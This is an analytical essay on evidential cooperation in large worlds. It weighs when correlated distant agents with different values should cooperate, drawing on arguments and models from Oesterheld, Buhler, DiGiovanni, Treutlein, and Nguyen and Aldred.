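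Some distant agents might also be negatively correlated with us, so that our cooperating is evidence that they defect. Oesterheld finds it implausible that many are. If we learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would presumably raise our estimate of how many others cooperate.

The harm from negative correlations is also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Oesterheld shows that among n agents the average covariance between pairs (a measure of how far their choices vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). If agents are equally likely to cooperate or defect, an average agent's cooperation is therefore evidence of at most one fewer cooperator elsewhere, compared with up to n − 1 more. This limit applies to averages, so it doesn't limit the harm for an individual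 agent with special reason to think her choices run contrary to others'.

### When agents with the same values cooperate too

The figure of 10 million counts only the extra cooperators. Some of them will share my values, and each of those who do gives up something I would have valued. An example that Oesterheld does not work through shows how much this matters.

Suppose there are two value systems with N agents each, and I hold one of them. An agent who cooperates gives up b_u for her own values and produces b_other for the other value system. Let d_same be how strongly I am correlated with agents who share my values, and d_other how strongly I am correlated with agents who don't.

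If I cooperate, I can expect N × d_other more cooperators in the other group, which brings my values N × d_other × b_other. I can also expect (N − 1) × d_same more cooperators among the others in my own group. Together with my own sacrifice, they cost my values (1 + (N − 1) × d_same) × b_u. I should therefore cooperate if

N × d_other × b_other > (1 + (N − 1) × d_same) × b_u.

The table gives the number of times b_u that b_other has to exceed.

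| Agents in each group (N) | d_same = 0.01, d_other = 0.01 | d_same = 0.5, d_other = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 505 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 500.05 |
| Limit as N grows | 1 | 500 |

With one agent in each group, this is the two-agent threshold. As N grows, my own sacrifice becomes a negligible part of the total cost, and only the ratio of d_same to d_other matters. If both are 0.01, large numbers almost entirely make up for the weak correlation, and b_other need only exceed b_u. But if I am much more strongly correlated with agents who share my values than with those who don't, as DiGiovanni suspects, adding more agents increases the costs along with the benefits. The threshold in the right-hand column never falls below 500, however many agents there are.

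Treutlein derives a condition of the same shape from beliefs about how common different agents are. He sorts players into types by their values and circumstances, and notes that when there are many players, what one of them does for her own values in her own region can be ignored. With two types, a compromise benefits a player's type if

p_other × b_other ≥ p_same × b_u,

where p_same and p_other are the probabilities she assigns to another player's being of her own type or of the other. If she thinks that 90% of agents are of her own type, b_other must be at least nine times b_u. If she is certain that all of them are, no trade is possible.

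Treutlein argues that these probabilities can also reflect her doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to her for ECL to work. When spending on each value system has square-root returns, the gains from trade fall as p_other falls, roughly in proportion to its square. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains fall more slowly.

A more general calculation, which proponents of ECL have discussed informally, allows agents to care about one another to different degrees. Each agent meets a random stranger and can give up 1 unit to bring the stranger r units. For every agent, let C be the correlation strength between that agent's choice and mine, and let K, from 0 to 1, be how much I care about what happens to that agent. The gains from the extra cooperation go to random strangers, so they are worth r × E[C] × E[K] to me, where E stands for the average over all agents.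 The costs fall on the cooperators themselves, so they count for E[C × K]. I should cooperate if

r × E[C] × E[K] > E[C × K].

If C and K are unrelated, E[C × K] equals E[C] × E[K], and any r above 1 is enough, however weak the correlations. If I am most strongly correlated with the agents I care about most, they make most of the sacrifices, and r has to be larger. The required r is lower than in the table because some of the strangers who receive help share my values. With two equally common value systems and correlation strengths of 0.5 and 0.001, an r of 2 is enough. If only one agent in a hundred shared my values, r would have to be above 83.

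The same calculation shows why a large number of agents gives a purely selfish agent little extra reason to cooperate. K is 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, so she places no value on the help that distant cooperators give to other people. In a universe of M agents, both E[K] and E[C × K] are 1/M, and the condition becomes r > 1/E[C]. This is the two-agent threshold with the average correlation strength in place of d, and it doesn't depend on M. If the average is 0.01, she should cooperate only when her help is worth more than 100 times what she gives up. Much the same holds for someone who cares only about near copies of herself, since nearly all of them would make the sacrifice whenever she did.

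## Whether agents with different values are correlated

A suffering reducer who cooperates hopes her choice is evidence that agents with other values are helping to reduce suffering. But if nearly all the agents whose choices correlate with hers are also suffering reducers, her choice is mainly evidence that they are making the same sacrifice. Some critics of ECL think we are in this situation and so have little to trade.

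### The argument from shared origins

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, drafted in 2023 and published later, Jim Buhler accepts that in theory any human should take part in ECL, but he doubts that it should change what anyone does. For ECL to give a person reason to act differently, she would need to be correlated with agents whose values differ from hers, find out what those values are and how common each is, and know how to act on that information.

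According to Buhler, two agents' choices are correlated only if the agents have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways, and have received compatible evidence. Agents who form beliefs in similar ways will reach the same view of whether their choices are linked when given the same information. Two followers of EDT can fail to meet these conditions if one concludes that their choices are linked and the other doesn't.

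Buhler thinks such matches are fragile. A person may react differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of whoever presents it. He uses himself as an example. On an ambitious day he would work out the conditions for correlation, look for evidence that he and the other player meet them, and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day he would assume that a correlation was too unlikely to be worth investigating, and defect.

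If matches are so hard to achieve, two agents who do match probably do so because they share genes, experiences or mental architecture, which also shape their values. Buhler imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, once against herself before lunch and once against a random superrational agent who shares no origin with her. Her earlier self is much more likely than the random agent to choose as she does. He compares this to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which usually have a common ancestor.

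Fragility weakens Alice's correlation with everyone, including agents who share her values. In a large universe, only the ratio between her correlation with those agents and her correlation with agents who have different values matters, so fragility alone doesn't favour one set of values over another. The argument from shared origins does affect that ratio, but the lunch example compares one near copy with one stranger, and strangers may vastly outnumber Alice's near copies.

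A simple model, which Buhler does not give, shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose two value systems have equally many holders. A share ε of those who hold Alice's values are near copies who always choose as she does, and her correlation strength with everyone else is d, whatever they value. In a very large population, she should then cooperate only if b_other exceeds b_u by a factor of about

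1 + ε/d.

If one in a billion of those who share her values is a near copy and d is one in a million, the near copies make almost no difference. If d is one in a trillion, her help must be worth about 1,000 times what she gives up to provide it. Buhler thinks a match between unrelated agents is so unlikely that he might well accept a d that small, but he estimates neither d nor the share of near copies. He allows that the gains from trade could still be large if there are enough correlated agents, even if very few of them have different values. But larger numbers would also increase the total that agents give up.

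Alice would also have to know whom to help. Buhler argues that she can't assume these agents have the values typical of superrational agents. An agent with different values must have become correlated with her in one of a few specific ways, which probably favour some values over others. To trace them, she would need simulations accurate enough to follow the effects of tiny differences, and these would probably take more resources than she could gain from the trade. He concludes that she should pursue her own values by default, because otherwise she is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain anything.

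Nguyen and Aldred (2024) are more hopeful in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which answers common objections. They suggest that even if we can cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, the values of those agents might roughly represent those of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all civilisations that evolved and their digital descendants. Buhler's point about narrow paths is a reason to doubt this, although he admits that it rests on intuition.

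He also said in 2023 that he was stating his views more strongly than he held them, and later added that the post doesn't necessarily reflect what he now thinks. He considers it superseded by DiGiovanni's post, which he thinks makes the same case better. (CLR's page dates that post to December 2025, but Buhler cites a version from 2024.) DiGiovanni's doubts are about humans and early AIs, though he thinks they probably apply to advanced superintelligences too. He bases his suspicion that correlations follow values on a model of how agents make decisions.

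### Whether values and decision procedures are independent

Oesterheld considers the objection that we might be correlated only with very close copies of ourselves, who would largely share our values. He is sceptical of it because a decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue its goals but not what those goals are, so agents with all kinds of values can use the same decision theory.

He illustrates this with a donation game for twenty sadists, who care only about torturing others and receive hours with a victim instead of dollars. If their choices are sufficiently correlated, each does best by cooperating, because that increases the total hours of torture. The reasoning that leads altruists to cooperate applies equally to the sadists, even though morally they ought to defect.

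Oesterheld uses the example to answer a different worry, that all agents with the right decision theory will discover the same moral truths and so have nothing to trade. He also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have significantly different values. Their disagreement is relevant to Buhler's argument too, because they share much of their origin. But two humans' values may differ very little compared with the range of values in a large universe.

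Values and decision procedures could be independent in principle but still correlated in practice. Oesterheld concedes this, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make ECL much less relevant. That is a judgement about how minds are distributed across the universe, and the example of the sadists can't support it, because it shows only which combinations of values and decision procedures are possible.

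A further difficulty with his reply to the close-copies objection is that part of it supports Buhler. He remarks that agents who follow EDT can use "all kinds of different mechanisms for assigning conditional probabilities", which helps to show how many kinds of mind can follow EDT. But two agents who assign conditional probabilities differently may disagree about what their choices are evidence of, and so choose differently even though both follow EDT.

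### One abstract commitment

Agents in different circumstances also have different options. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, another agent can pay $1 to give you $10, while you can send them any sum and they receive exactly what you send. It isn't clear how much you would have to send for your choice to correspond to their paying. Nguyen and Aldred mention an argument in unpublished work that such differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

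They answer that agents can cooperate by making the same abstract commitment, which is to do their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. They are optimistic that the idea would occur naturally to many different agents, that agents can commit to this, and that all of them face reasonably similar situations when deciding whether to. A suffering reducer and an art lover would then face nearly the same choice, though they would carry out the commitment in completely different ways.

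If they are right, the details that make Buhler's matches fragile matter less, because fewer of them bear on such a general question. A commenter on their post calls the claim "a huge crux" for how common and relevant ECL is. The commenter is unconvinced, but finds the claim plausible enough to count somewhat in ECL's favour.

The commenter mainly doubts that sincerely intending to do something makes one's future self do it. Suppose Alice makes the commitment today, and next year gets a chance to do far more for other values than for her own. If she takes it, her decision will be about that particular opportunity, so it will be evidence about agents who decide as she does in similar situations, and perhaps not about agents who are considering the general commitment.

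Alice could try to bind herself by cruder means, such as living among people with different values until she shares some of their concerns. The commenter would be wary of changing one's values irreversibly because of an argument with so many uncertain steps. Unlike an ideal agent, a human can't arrange to change back if the argument turns out to be confused. The more specific Alice's method becomes, the less her choice also resembles the one distant agents face.

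This objection applies most strongly to humans. An agent that could rewrite its own goals might be able to make the commitment binding, and an updateless agent would follow the policy without having to bind itself.

### Whether the correlation survives being relied on

If Alice helps because of ECL, then under Oesterheld's rule about reasons her choice is evidence only about agents who would act for the same reason. To apply the rule, she has to know which features of her situation are part of her reason. Oesterheld compares this to a difficulty in Kant's ethics, where one must identify the principle behind an act before asking whether everyone could follow it.

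People often do this without any theory. In Oesterheld's example, Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. When Bob later injures his left arm, we don't expect him to bandage his right one. We see that Anna wanted to stop the bleeding, so we expect Bob to bandage his left arm for the same reason. This is harder with distant agents because we don't know their circumstances or how they think.

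Relying on a correlation may also destroy it. A comment on Nguyen and Aldred's post describes someone who is similar to you except that you reason about ECL and they don't. If you cooperate because of that reasoning, you are acting on the one thing you don't have in common. You therefore need reason to think the correlation still holds after you take it into account, and the other agent may need the same.

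A reply in that discussion accepts that the reasoning is often circular in this way but denies that it has to be. In principle, your choice could be evidence about whether a rock will fall, even though the rock doesn't reason about you. So evidence can run in only one direction. Nguyen and Aldred consider a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie. This makes sense if each agent helps the one whose choice is evidence about their own, because Alice's choice to help Charlie is then evidence that Bob will help her.

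Agents may also disagree about how strongly they are correlated, and they may never learn which of them is right. Alice may well discover that she is wrong about an ordinary fact, but she would have to cooperate to test a belief about what Bob would do if she cooperated.

Suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes Bob will match. She studies how he reasons, concludes that he would react badly, and decides against it. Bob had studied his own likely response and expected to reciprocate. They lose the trade, and because Alice never made the commitment, neither learns whose prediction was right. The same thing could happen repeatedly.

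Such agents might still come to agree if the methods that work best for testable predictions also settle the untestable ones. Alice and Bob could at least run the test if they chose to, whereas in ECL an agent wouldn't find out how distant agents had responded even after it cooperated.

### What a consistent belief can justify

Treutlein models evidential reasoning with dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a joint belief about what everyone will do. This belief may link their choices, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player treats the others' choices as independent of her own. Any action a player might take under this belief must be at least as good for her as the alternatives, taking into account what choosing each one would tell her about the others' choices.

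In Treutlein's example, two value systems are equally common. An agent who cooperates produces 2 units for each of them, while an agent who defects produces 3 units for her own values and none for the other's. Agents with the same values always act alike. For someone who shares the universe with ten others, the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 12 + 10 × P(C | C)

defect: 18 + 10 × P(C | D),

where both probabilities refer to agents with the other values. If she is certain that those agents choose as she does, she gets 22 by cooperating and 18 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. In general she should cooperate only if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.6. With just one other agent she should always defect, since cooperating brings at most 4 units and defecting at least 4.5.

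If everyone is certain to cooperate, a player's defection has zero probability, so one can't ordinarily calculate how likely the others would be to defect given that defection. Treutlein solves this problem by starting with a small probability that all the players defect and letting it shrink towards zero. However small that probability gets, a player who considers defecting should expect the others to defect too.

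A belief in mutual cooperation can be consistent, but so can many other beliefs. Treutlein proves that any arrangement in which every type of player does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the players believe that if any one of them departed from the arrangement, the others would play the Nash equilibrium. The result covers both a fair compromise and one that gives nearly all the gains to a single value system. Universal defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

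Consistency gives Alice no reason to think that distant agents with different values are correlated with her. If the players believe that their choices are independent, the only equilibria are Nash equilibria, and a sceptic who believes this and defects is as consistent as a proponent who cooperates. Treutlein acknowledges that assuming all players share one belief is too restrictive unless something produces that belief, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation.

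### When a group leaves the compromise

So far the free rider has been a single agent, or a set of similar agents who each reason alone. Agents with different values can also defect as a group by helping only one another. A compromise is coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by doing this.

Suppose A and B can each give up 1 unit to produce 10 for others, while C can give up 1 to produce only 4. (The numbers are not Treutlein's.) If each divides its help equally between the other two, A and B each gain 6 on net and C gains 9. If A and B help only each other, they each gain 9, so they do better by leaving C out.

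Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises the product of the parties' gains, can be unstable. Whether any stable compromise exists depends on how the outsiders respond when a group leaves to cooperate on its own. A stable compromise always exists if values are additive and the group expects the outsiders to choose, from the responses that are efficient for them, the one that is worst for the group. If the outsiders instead go back to serving only their own values, there may be no stable compromise that leaves everyone at least as well off as without cooperation. This is because two agents who cooperate can make a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and they may prefer that to a compromise that protects the third.

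If A and B exclude C because C has little to offer, stronger agents may exclude A and B for the same reason. This deters A and B from excluding C only if they are correlated with those stronger agents. Oesterheld leaves open whether superrational agents would form clusters based on how strongly they are correlated. He considers this question especially relevant if correlations are strongest among agents with the same values. Members of a cluster can trade with each other only if the cluster contains more than one value system.

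### Agents who might choose the opposite

Oesterheld doubts that many agents are negatively correlated with us, partly because it makes little evolutionary sense for agents to reason much as we do and then invert the result.

His lower limit on the average covariance, −1/(4(n − 1)), holds because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. Each of the n agents has a variance of at most 1/4, so the covariances over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs must sum to at least −n/4. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the limit.

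Oesterheld's limit on the average covariance still allows strong negative correlations between agents with different values. Suppose half of all agents share my values and always choose as I do, the other half always do the opposite, and each half is equally likely to be the one that cooperates. The number of cooperators is then always n/2, and the average covariance is exactly at the limit, which is close to zero in a large population. Yet my cooperating would be evidence that every agent with the other values defects.

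This case is far-fetched, because there is no obvious reason why a difference in values should reverse a choice about cooperation. Treutlein raises a milder possibility, that superrational agents might take their own cooperation as a sign that agents who reason differently are more likely to defect. Treutlein's model treats the two groups' choices as independent, a simplification Treutlein doesn't consider entirely realistic.

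Oesterheld also suggests a prudential argument for assuming that positive correlations dominate. If they didn't, our choices would matter very little. He is unsure whether this works, since it depends on how likely we think the different covariances are. The argument fails in the divided population, where my choice is evidence about every other agent and cooperating is a serious mistake.
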